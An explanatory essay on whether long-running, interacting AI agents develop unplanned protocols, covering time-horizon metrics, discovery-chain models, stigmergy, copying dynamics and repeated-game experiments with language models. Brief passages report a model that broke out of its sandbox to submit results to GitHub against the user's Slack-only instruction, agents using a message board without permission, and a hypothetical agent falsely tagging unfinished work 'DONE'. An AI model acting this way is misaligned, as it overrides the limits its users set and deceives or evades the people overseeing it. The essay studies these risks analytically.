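# Does long autonomous operation make interacting AI agents develop unplanned protocols and strategies?

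## What does it mean to say that long autonomy drives emergent behaviour?

Many people think that the longer AI agents run and interact without a person directing them, the more likely they are to develop strategies and ways of communicating that nobody designed. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and using tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment.

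Suppose a company sets ten agents to repair a large program and gives them one folder for notes. The instructions don't specify a format for the notes. One agent begins a note with the word "DONE". Another copies the word because the last note it read had it. By evening, without being told to, the agents are starting every note with "DONE" or "BLOCKED" and skipping notes that have neither word. An agent that joins on the second day has to use these tags for the others to read its notes.

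### Terms

Autonomy, in its plain sense, means that an agent takes initiative, acting without explicit human instruction at each step. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of the risks that arise when language models exchange messages, adds a sense that applies only to groups, whose members "coordinate, compete, and infer each other's intentions". The claim that long autonomy drives emergent behaviour requires only the plain sense.

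Emergent behaviour is a pattern that arises from agents' interaction without any designer specifying it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, a call for research proposals, uses the term for behaviours, goals and capabilities that appear only in the system the agents form. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) illustrate the idea by comparing an ant colony with a single ant.

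The definition is harder to apply to language models than to ants because the models learn from human text, which is full of to-do lists and status labels. Every agent could therefore use the label "DONE" before interacting with the others. If each agent would have tagged its notes that way when working alone, ten agents doing so is no more emergent than ten people independently dating their letters. The shared label is emergent only if the agents settled on it through interaction, and another group with the same model and instructions might have settled on "COMPLETE" instead.

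Such an agreement is a convention, a regularity that agents follow because they expect the others to follow it. A protocol is a shared way of encoding, addressing and answering messages, and usually combines several conventions. The ten agents would have a protocol if they also named the intended reader after the tag and answered every "BLOCKED" note before starting new work. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions based on what others do or are likely to do. One of the agents might exploit the convention by labelling unfinished work "DONE" so that the others keep away from its files, a strategy the company would welcome much less than the tags.

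### What "long" can mean

At least five quantities go by the name of length in this debate.

Run length is how long one agent operates without human direction, measured in hours, steps or tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). The number of interactions is how many exchanges agents have with each other, and two fast agents can have thousands in an hour. Training time is the number of episodes or updates over which learning changes an agent's parameters. A language-model agent's parameters are usually fixed while it works, so a week of running usually adds no training time, although its notes and memory files may grow.

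Expected future interaction is how much longer the agents expect to keep interacting. Game theorists express it as a continuation probability, the chance that an interaction goes on for another round. At 0.9 an interaction lasts ten rounds on average, and at 0.99 it lasts a hundred. Pairs of agents can differ in this even in their first round, because one pair may expect to meet again while another does not. Finally, there is the lifetime of a shared record, which is any place where one agent can leave text or files that another can later read.

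A small change to the example shows how these can differ. Suppose the company runs one agent at a time, replacing it with a fresh one every 20 minutes, for 30 days with the same folder. The run length is 20 minutes, but the folder lasts a month, and 2,160 agents pass through it, each reading what its predecessors left. Training time is zero. Each agent's future is short, and it never meets its successor. By contrast, a single agent that watches a server for the same 30 days without contact with any other has a run length 2,160 times greater, but nobody to form a convention with. Both arrangements use 720 agent-hours (the number of agents multiplied by the hours each one runs), so that measure doesn't distinguish them either. If tags appeared in the folder, it would be odd to credit them to long-running agents, since each agent ran for only 20 minutes and only the folder lasted the month.

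Even hours can mislead, since time in a simulation can run at a different speed from real time. Project Sid, an experiment with agents in the game Minecraft, lasted four hours in real time and twelve days in the game. These figures come from *Emergence World* (2026), by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, who built a later simulation at the company Emergence AI.

### METR's time horizon

Forecasts and press reports often describe agents by their time horizon, a figure in hours that comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which an agent should succeed at a stated rate, normally 50% or 80%. The figure looks like a run length, but it doesn't measure how long the agent operates.

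To find it, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the agent's chance of success is modelled as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

where a and b are numbers fitted to that agent. The chance is one half when a equals b ln t, which makes the 50% horizon e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is e^((a − ln 4)/b), which is shorter. No term in the formula stands for the time that the agent itself spends.

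METR's FAQ says that the horizon is not the length of time that agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Doing more work doesn't lengthen the horizon either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent could spend days on them without showing a horizon above one hour. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 had worked for over seven hours, but METR measured the same model's 50% horizon at about 80 minutes on its task suite.

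*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. More recent accounts give a doubling time of four months, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite", so the figure is best read as a minimum. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR's staff considered none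 of the model-designed evaluations useful.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

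Horizons also look shorter on everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks favour clean tasks with mechanical scoring and so overstate what agents manage in practice. This has limited relevance to emergence, because an agent that fails at a four-hour task may still run for four hours, in contact with other agents the whole time.

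Run length and time horizon nevertheless tend to rise together. Harder tasks take more steps, and people leave an agent alone for longer once it has stopped failing early. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had been 23% in March, and use of agents grew as that rate rose. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that use rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, with a workday defined as eight hours of continuous operation. That is about 46 agent-hours in a 24-hour day, so at least some of the work must run in parallel. By mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers were running four or more agents at once.

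Agents' ability, agent-hours and the number of agents running at once are all increasing over the same period. If the agents of 2026 show more unplanned coordination than those of 2024, that comparison alone does not show which of these changes produced it.

### A testable form of the claim

A falsifiable version of the claim is that longer operation raises the chance, variety or complexity of unplanned conventions when the agents, their number and their environment are kept the same. The chance is the share of runs in which at least one such convention appears, and variety is the number of different ones. Complexity is harder to define, but one could count the kinds of message in a protocol or the earlier moves a strategy takes into account.

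A weaker claim, easily confused with this one, is that longer runs merely reveal more emergent behaviour. If the ten agents have a 1% chance of hitting on a new convention in each hour, whatever has happened before, the chance of at least one in T hours is 1 − 0.99^T. That is 1% for an hour, 21% for a day and 63% for a hundred hours, even though the agents are no more likely to invent one in the hundredth hour than in the first. A hundred separate one-hour runs would give the same 63%.

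A rising curve is therefore not enough to separate the two claims. A test that could would compare hundred-hour runs with batches of a hundred one-hour runs, using the same total agent-hours and wiping memories and files after each short run. If the long runs produce more conventions, or kinds that the short runs never produce, then something is building up over time. If the results are the same, running for longer has only given conventions more chances to appear. The test would also need runs of several lengths in between, because a convention that takes three hours to spread through a group would favour the long runs without giving any reason to expect more from the fourth hour onwards.

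A long run can also reveal an existing disposition by reaching a situation that a short run doesn't. For example, agents that would hoard a shared budget when it runs low will look cooperative until then. An experimenter can check for this by placing fresh agents directly in the late situation. If they hoard at once, the disposition was there from the start, and the long run only brought about the shortage.

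### Who makes the claim

Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI come closest to saying outright that long autonomy drives emergent behaviour. They write that the dynamics that matter most in autonomous systems, including drift in behaviour and the influence of agents on one another, "only emerge over time". They also say that a simulation has to run long enough "for small effects to compound". This is the strong claim, because compounding means that effects build on earlier ones, not just that a longer run gives them more chances to occur. Their experiment ran five simulated societies for 15 days each and varied the underlying model, so it did not test the effect of duration, which they list among the things to vary in future work. They also report that the societies had visibly diverged within the first week, so it is unclear how much the second week added.

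Bisconti and colleagues make a related argument about repeated exchanges. Each message changes the context in which the receiving model reasons, its reply changes the sender's context, and small differences can grow over many rounds. One result they list is semantic drift, in which agents gradually come to use the same key terms in different senses. The argument depends on the number of interactions, and a fast group of agents could complete enough of them in minutes. They describe their framework as conceptual, with experiments still to come.

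The Cooperative AI Foundation treats the question as open. It wants to fund research into the conditions under which unexpected goals and capabilities emerge from multiple agents, how robust they are and "how quickly they can occur". It suggests comparing conditions such as the degree of competition, access to particular resources and the features of the task, but does not list running time.

Other sources emphasise factors besides duration. SIPRI's essay describes agents as able to act without human intervention "over extended periods", but its discussion of emergence focuses on scale, meaning many agents interacting across different systems. According to a summary by Bisconti and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Those categories describe how agents relate to each other,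 and any of them could in principle occur in a short encounter.

The disagreement matters in practice because developers usually test agents one at a time, for minutes or hours, and then deploy them alongside others for much longer. An unplanned convention may be harmless or even useful, as the "DONE" tags were. It may also be a code that human supervisors can't read, or a channel between agents that their operators wanted to keep apart, like the message board that METR found OpenAI's agents had used without permission in July 2026. If long runs only give such conventions more chances to appear, developers can look for them by running many short tests in parallel. If the conventions build up over time, any number of short tests will miss them, and developers need either tests as long as the deployment or a way to clear what accumulates.

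## Why would more running time produce more new protocols and strategies?

There are four plausible mechanisms. A longer run contains more trials, and so more chances to hit on something new. It leaves room for chains, in which one discovery makes the next possible. Notes and memories accumulate, so that later work starts further along. And agents adapt to each other until an early accident becomes a convention. (The prospect of meeting again can also change what agents do, but it works through their incentives and can do so in the first minute.)

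If longer runs only give agents more trials, that would support only the weak claim that long runs reveal more emergent behaviour. Chains, accumulation and adaptation could support the strong claim that something builds up during a run. The mechanisms would also produce different curves over time, so an experiment with runs of several lengths could in principle distinguish them.

### More trials

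Suppose that in each hour of work an agent has a chance p of hitting on a particular idea, such as leaving messages for other agents in the names of files. Its chance of missing the idea in that hour is 1 − p. If N agents run for T hours each, and every agent-hour is an independent attempt, the idea stays unknown only if all NT attempts miss. The chance that at least one agent finds it is therefore

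1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

If p is 1 in 10,000, a group has about a 9.5% chance of finding the idea within 1,000 total agent-hours and about a 63% chance within 10,000. Each additional thousand agent-hours adds less to the chance, and the tenth thousand adds fewer than four percentage points, because many groups would already have found the idea by then.

N and T appear in the formula only as a product, so agents and hours are interchangeable. A thousand agents running for ten hours have the same 63% chance as ten agents running for a thousand hours. If there are many possible ideas, each with its own p, the easy ones tend to turn up early and the rare ones later. The number of different ideas found keeps growing, but more and more slowly, and it still depends only on total agent-hours.

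OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the risk of long runs as "more opportunities to take unwanted actions". In one of its cases, a model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. The user had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the public internet, and then made the submission. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

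Running time was necessary in this case but not sufficient. A model that stops at the first obstacle makes no more attempts in ten hours than in ten minutes, so the models also differed in how many attempts they made per hour. Because the case compares different models, it can't show how extra hours would affect a single model.

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, until it trained them to do better. With such forgetting, p in the formula would depend on how long an agent has been running. An agent told to keep out of a folder may be more likely to start using it in its fiftieth hour than in its first, if it has lost track of the instruction by then. Running one agent for fifty hours would then carry more risk than running fifty agents for one hour each.

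### Chains of discoveries

Most protocols need more than one idea. To send messages through file names, an agent has to notice that other agents list the same folder and realise that they see the names even if they never open the files. It then has to find a way to mark a name for a particular reader, which is useless without the first two ideas.

Suppose, then, that a strategy needs k discoveries in a fixed order, and that an agent makes the next one at a constant rate r per hour. The number of discoveries it could make in T hours follows a Poisson distribution with mean rT, and its chance of completing the chain is

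1 − e^(−rT) × [1 + rT + (rT)²/2! + … + (rT)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

When rT is small, this chance is about (rT)^k / k!. Doubling the time therefore multiplies it by about 2^k, or about eight for a chain of three, while doubling the number of isolated agents only doubles it.

The difference is large even in a small example. Let r be 0.1 an hour, so that a discovery takes ten hours on average.

| Arrangement | Chance of a single discovery | Chance of three in order |
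|---|---|---|
| One agent for one hour | 9.5% | 0.015% |
| One agent for ten hours | 63% | 8% |
| Ten isolated agents for one hour each | 63% | 0.15% |
| Ten agents for one hour, sharing every discovery | 63% | 8% |

All but the single agent working for one hour use ten agent-hours. If one discovery is enough, it makes no difference how those hours are divided. If three are needed, one long run is about fifty times as likely to succeed as ten short isolated runs. (The 8% comes from the full formula. The approximation would give 17%, since rT is 1 and no longer small.)

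The gap disappears if agents immediately share everything they find. Ten such agents, each making an average of 0.1 discoveries an hour, progress as fast as a single agent making 1 an hour. A shared record can do the same for agents that run at different times. If thirty of the 20-minute agents from the company's folder run one after another and each starts from nothing, the chance that any of them completes the chain is about 0.02%. If each continues from where the last one stopped, the chance is 8%, the same as for one agent running for ten hours.

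The curve for a chain starts almost flat, accelerates and later levels off. In this example it is steepest at 20 hours, when the chance has reached 32%, and the chance passes 87% at 50 hours. Scaling up the 0.015% measured in one-hour tests in proportion to time would give 0.15% after ten hours, which is too low by a factor of fifty.

These numbers illustrate the logic and were not measured in a real system. The model assumes that every step is equally hard, that attempts are independent, that agents forget nothing, and that only one route leads to the strategy. It also assumes that sharing is instant and takes no effort, and that agents always read and believe what others share. Real groups will share less perfectly, so their chance of finding the strategy should be somewhere between 0.15% and 8%. If the steps can be completed in any order, a single agent's one-hour chance rises from 0.015%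 to 0.09%, but doubling the time still makes it eight times as high.

The model also shows why comparing newer agents with older ones can't isolate the effect of run length. The rate r and the time T appear only as a product, so finding each step twice as fast has the same effect as running twice as long.

### Traces that outlast the agent

Biologists studied how short-lived efforts add up long before language models existed. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word stigmergy to explain how termites repair a nest when each seems to be working on its own. According to Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, he concluded that the termites coordinate through the nest itself. A particular arrangement of soil prompts a termite to add to it, and the changed arrangement prompts the next action, by the same termite or another.

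A mud wasp of the genus *Paralastor* is the clearest example of the chain. It builds a funnel over its nest entrance in five stages, beginning with a stem about three centimetres long, and each finished stage is the stimulus for the next. In a 1978 experiment, Smith made a hole in the neck of a funnel that had reached its third stage. The hole resembled the opening that normally sets off construction, and the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first. Theraulaz and Bonabeau conclude that a misleading trace can restart work that is already done, and that a second wasp could take over at any stage if wasps can't distinguish their own work from another's. In the chain model, the second wasp wouldn't have to repeat the steps already built.

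Heylighen's *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (2016) extends the idea beyond insects to any work that leaves a trace in the environment and so stimulates further work. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) lists the four components of his account: an agent, a medium, a trace, and a rule that links traces to later actions. The company's folder is the medium, a note tagged "BLOCKED" is a trace, and the rule is the agents' habit of dealing with such notes before starting anything new. The agent that writes a note doesn't need to know who will read it, and may have stopped running by then.

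Computer scientists designed a similar arrangement. Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system from Carnegie-Mellon University, consisted of independent programs that communicated only through a shared database called the blackboard. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, describe each program as a condition paired with an action. One program might post a guess about a syllable, which would meet the condition of another that looked for words. That program's guess would then trigger a third that assembled phrases. If a sound could have been either "till" or "tell", the blackboard could hold both guesses until other evidence favoured one. The system handled connected speech with a vocabulary of a thousand words and interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly.

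Hearsay-II also had a controller that directed effort to the most promising next step. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) uses the presence of such a controller to distinguish a classical blackboard from stigmergy, in which nothing decides which agent acts next.

Language-model agents can start coordinating through shared files without anyone planning it. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes a week in which ten engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks set many coding agents to work in one repository. To catch errors early, the engineers told the agents to save and merge their changes continually. The repository also held the agents' plans, so each agent began to receive updates on the others' progress along with their code. When one agent marked a line of a plan as in progress, the others left that line alone, and when it finished, they used its notes and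 built on the result.

Nobody intended this behaviour, and the engineers noticed it only after a couple of days. But Edwards-Alexander traces it to a single instruction, and it weakened when the team told the agents to push changes less often to relieve an overloaded build system. The change in instructions opened a channel. The hours of running don't seem to have caused the behaviour; they only gave people time to notice it.

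A controlled experiment suggests the same. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents small arithmetic tasks and a shared store for intermediate results. No prompt mentioned that the store was shared or that other agents existed. Two of the agents each held half of one calculation. For example, each could add up the digits of its own number, but the required answer was the product of the two sums.

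In one run with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, all four agents looked at the store, found it empty and saved what they had. Two of them, who were partners, looked again, read each other's entries and submitted the right product. This took them six steps each and less than three minutes in all. The other two agents had saved their results under the same name, so one result overwrote the other. One of these agents then read back a number that wasn't its own, judged it wrong and submitted its own correct answer, so a misleading trace doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

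The researchers ran the experiment in two independently built versions. With a shared store, the partners both succeeded in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. With private stores that looked identical to the agents, they never succeeded. When the researchers deleted a sentence telling agents to "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of Astra runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions. The agents still looked at the store when they started, but they had stopped by the time their partner had written something.

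A little extra time can matter a great deal if agents use it to check the record again, and nothing here suggests that coordination requires hours. But the tasks needed only one exchange, so the experiment can't show how much a record would help agents through a long chain of exchanges. Abrahamsson and colleagues found that all four models they tested would retrieve a partner's value that was already in the store when the models started, which is how a newcomer inherits earlier work.

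If accumulation is the main mechanism, the complexity of a group's protocols should rise in steps. It would stay level while agents search, jump when one of them records something useful, and hold at the new level even as individual agents join or leave. Experimenters would have to look at single runs to see the steps, because groups make discoveries at different times and averaging over many groups would blur the steps into a smooth curve. The rise could also accelerate if some records make searching easier, as an index of past failures might.

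### How an accident becomes a convention

In the mechanisms described so far, a protocol spreads because it works. Agents may also adopt a practice just because others have, and it can then persist whether or not it was a good choice.

Grassé's termites build pillars this way. At first the workers drop pellets of soil at random. The pellets carry a pheromone, a chemical signal that attracts other workers, so a heap that happens to grow larger than the others attracts more workers, who add pellets and make it still more attractive. Theraulaz and Bonabeau call this a snowball effect and note that such a system has several possible stable outcomes. Which one it reaches depends on small chance events near the beginning.

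A simple model called a Pólya urn shows why early accidents matter so much. A page begins with one note tagged "DONE" and one tagged "COMPLETE", and each newcomer adds a note, copying the tag of an existing note picked at random. The first newcomer raises one tag's share from a half to two thirds. The hundredth shifts it by less than one percentage point, because the page already holds 101 notes. As the page grows, the share settles at a value that, from this starting point, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. If newcomers instead see only the last ten notes, one tag eventually drops out of view, and after that nobody can copy it.

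De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found a rule much like this among thousands of agents that had started to edit a small public wiki. The probability that an agent chose an option was close to that option's share of what the agent could see. The current page influenced the choice most, followed by the stream of recent edits, and older material influenced it only weakly. Models based on copying alone reproduced a pattern in which each page was internally consistent but differed from other pages.

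Lütje's analysis of the same wiki gives a reason not to assume that the agents imitated one another, even though their formats converged within a day. Lütje used the server's log to check which pages newcomers had requested before they adopted one of the shared markers. Among newcomers whose first written page did not yet carry a marker, 40.2% of those who went on to adopt one had earlier requested other pages that contained it, compared with 31.7% of those who did not adopt one. Lütje at first read the gap as evidence that the markers passed from agent to agent, but withdrew that reading because agents already inclined to use a marker may have chosen different pages. Even if a copying model fits the overall pattern well, that fit does not establish that any particular agent copied.

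The formats may not have helped the agents. Across 510 groups of agents whose progress was visible, Lütje found no robust positive link between coordination and progress on the task, although the records don't show whether the agents' answers were correct.

If adaptation is the cause, the share of agents that follow a convention should rise quickly and then level off. Variety within each group should fall as one option takes over. Repeating the experiment with fresh groups should produce different conventions, and those differences should last, unless training had already given all the agents the same preference. Running the agents longer would then strengthen existing conventions and, after the initial period, make new ones rarer.

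Bisconti and colleagues expect the number of distinct problems to grow faster than the number of agents or messages. They propose measuring how long an error takes to reach half the agents, which would be a good test of this.

### When more time adds nothing

More running time doesn't help if the agents can't make the discovery at all. Erman and colleagues say that any problem solver like theirs needs at least one sequence of available steps that leads to a correct answer. With private stores, the agents of Abrahamsson and colleagues had no such sequence, because neither partner had the other's number. More time would have given them only more guesses. In the formula for trials, p is then zero or close to it, so the curve stays flat.

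A behavior that never appears in an experiment may be rare rather than impossible. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash never read another agent's entry in 100 runs with a shared store. The 95% confidence interval for its chance of doing so extends to 4% per run, and at that rate another 100 runs would almost certainly include at least one success. The models in the experiment differed mainly in whether they wrote anything down. Once an entry was visible to an agent that hadn't written it, it was read in 493 of 501 runs. More hours might not change a model's tendency to keep its results out of the store, but adding one agent that readily writes entries might be enough to start an exchange.

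Memory can also disappear faster than agents build on it. If the agent that had an 8% chance of completing its chain in ten hours loses everything it has found at the end of each hour, its chance falls to 0.15%, the same as for ten isolated agents. Termites face a similar problem. When there are too few builders, the pheromone on a pellet fades before the next worker passes. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe a critical density of builders below which no pillar emerges. More workers can push a colony over that threshold, but more hours with the same few workers can't. According to Lütje, Khushiyant found a comparable threshold for artificial agents, which gained more from traces in their environment than from private memory only when the traces were dense enough.

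The formulas treat ten agents as ten independent searches, but agents that run on the same model with the same instructions may try much the same things. If their attempts were identical, ten agents would have the same 9.5% chance of a discovery in an hour as one agent, rather than the 63% in the table. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the real chance should lie between the two. Extra hours also add less than the formulas imply if an agent keeps returning to the same few approaches.

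*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), by Park and colleagues, describes a system in which identical agents share a log of findings and evidence against failed approaches. To keep the agents from converging too soon, the system requires each one to claim an approach before starting by creating a numbered folder that no other agent can take, and the instructions warn against agreeing too early. A shared record needs a safeguard like this because agents that copy what they see explore less, even though the record also helps them complete chains of steps by sparing them from repeating each other's work.

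Finally, behaviour can reach a fixed point, a state that reproduces itself. *Paralastor* stops building after the fifth stage because nothing in the finished funnel prompts a sixth. A convention that everyone follows is also a fixed point, and populations of language models settle on shared names in laboratory games. On the wiki, the formats converged within a day, although agents were active for more than five weeks.

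Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* that agents settle partly because of how researchers build their simulations. With fixed tasks and a fixed environment, agents run out of things to adapt to. If agents and their surroundings keep changing each other, Chen and colleagues expect unanticipated behaviour to keep appearing over long periods. Their position paper doesn't test this idea, but the reasoning holds as far as it goes, since a system can't settle while each response creates a new stimulus.

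The responses need not be new in kind. When paper wasps of the genus *Polistes* build a comb, each added cell changes where the next can go, and the number of possible sites grows with the comb. Unlike the mud wasp, they don't run out of stimuli, and a mature nest can have about 150 cells. But the wasps follow the same two or three local rules each time they add a cell, and the hundredth cell is the same sort as the tenth. Agents may likewise keep adding notes to a folder until it holds ten thousand, without developing any convention that wasn't there after the first hundred.

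## Does the prospect of a long future change how agents treat each other?

An agent that expects to meet another agent again has a reason to treat it well, because the other can retaliate later. This incentive exists from their first exchange. Game theorists study it with a simple repeated game. The same reasoning applies to cooperation that outsiders would rather prevent, such as sellers keeping prices high without agreeing to do so.

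### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Two self-interested players who meet once will therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although both could have had 3.

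Now suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ, the continuation probability. One player follows a rule called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the other defects and then to defect forever. An opponent who always cooperates with this player can expect a total of

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

An opponent who defects straight away gets 5 once and at most 1 in each later round:

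5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

The future doesn't have to be very long, since a game at δ = 0.5 lasts two rounds on average. Two players who both follow grim trigger can cooperate from the start, and neither gains by being the only one to depart from it. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies an equilibrium.

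### More possible outcomes

Raising the continuation probability δ further makes other equilibria possible. If both players punish any break from a pattern of play with permanent defection, the same kind of calculation gives the lowest δ at which each pattern can last.

| Pattern | Average points per round | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| The players take turns defecting | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.25 |
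| Both always cooperate | 3 and 3 | 0.5 |
| One always cooperates, the other only every second round | 1.5 and 4 | about 0.84 |

The last pattern is unfair, but the exploited player still does better than the 1 point per round it would get if cooperation broke down. This pattern also needs the longest future of the four. A pair can sustain it if they expect to play for ten rounds, but not for two.

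The general result is the folk theorem. Roughly, if δ is close enough to 1, an equilibrium exists for any achievable combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. In this game, a player can guarantee itself 1 point per round by always defecting.

A longer expected future therefore allows more outcomes, good and bad, but the theorem does not determine which will occur. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however long the future is. Predicting that long-lived agents will cooperate, or that they will collude, requires further information about their training, instructions or past interactions.

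### When the players know the last round

The derivation assumed that another round was always possible. If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in round 99, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, holds whether the game has ten rounds or ten thousand. Many agents work under a deadline or a step limit, so it could apply to them.

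Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson replied in 1982 that the argument holds only if each player is certain that the other is self-interested and calculating. Suppose there is a small chance that the other player follows tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying its opponent's last move. Cooperating with such a player is the better choice until near the end. A calculating player therefore has a reason to cooperate too, in order to be mistaken for one. Kreps and colleagues showed that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the size of that initial chance but not on the length of the game. If the limit is 20 rounds, a ten-round game may contain no cooperation, but a thousand-round game must contain at least 980 rounds of it. A longer game therefore leads to more cooperation here, even though both players know when it will end.

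Benoit and Krishna gave a different reply in 1985, for games in which a single round has several equilibria. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, but suppose the players can also sabotage each other. If both do so, each gets −2, and if only one does, both get −3. Mutual sabotage is then also an equilibrium, because a player who stops alone loses another point. In a two-round game, the players can therefore cooperate in the first round and credibly threaten to sabotage each other in the second if anyone defects. A player who defects would gain 2 points in the first round but lose 3 in the second, so both cooperate in the first.

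### Looking ahead and looking back

The continuation probability δ concerns only future rounds. If it stays the same, players can expect as many more rounds in the fiftieth round as in the first. They may learn from their shared past what to expect from each other, but that past doesn't add to the incentive that future rounds provide. With a fixed deadline, the longer agents have been running, the less time they have left together. Two agents in the final hour of a week-long run have at most an hour left to interact, while two that have just started have almost the whole week.

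The effect depends on the number of rounds left, not the number of hours. No single agent has to last through all those rounds, as long as the goal extends across them. A shop can keep a good reputation while its cashiers change every day, if each cashier cares about the shop's future and can find out what happened before. The 20-minute agents in the company's folder could behave the same way if their instructions were to protect the team's interests over the month and the notes showed which other teams had kept their promises.

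### Language models in repeated games

The clearest test changes only the chance of another round. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, did this with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They entered models from OpenAI and Google in tournaments against ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each tournament began with two copies of each player, 24 in all, and ran for five phases in which every player played every other. Successful players gained copies between phases and unsuccessful ones lost them. Before each move, the models received the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after that round.

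The newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, cooperated at these rates:

| Chance of ending after each round | Continuation probability | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's behaviour fits the theory well. It cooperated most of the time when δ was above 0.5 and almost never when δ was below it. When the chance of ending is 75%, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before either player has seen the other act. The drop in cooperation to 2.2% must therefore come largely from looking ahead rather than from reacting to past moves.

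GPT-4o mini didn't adjust to the short future, and selection had eliminated it from that tournament by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it as becoming more cooperative as the future shrank, but its rise to 95.7% cooperation may partly reflect the shorter matches. A player that opens by cooperating and retaliates only when provoked will look more cooperative in short matches because it has less time to retaliate.

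The models also wrote an explanation for each move. In a coded sample, Gemini mentioned the game's length in about 95% of its explanations, and OpenAI's models did so in about 76%. When the chance of ending was 25%, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the moves where it mentioned the length and in 81.6% of those where it didn't. This is consistent with thinking about the end making Gemini less cooperative, but it's only a correlation. A model may instead decide to defect and then mention the possible end as a justification.

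Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, although each run contained hundreds of matches. The prisoner's dilemma is also a textbook game, and a model could have learned from its training text to defect in short games. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorised strategies would help little against unfamiliar opponents and with random endings. That may be true of the later moves, but "defect when the game is nearly over" is an easy rule to memorise. It is unclear whether the same models would adjust their behaviour to the length of the future in a less recognisable situation, such as sharing a budget.

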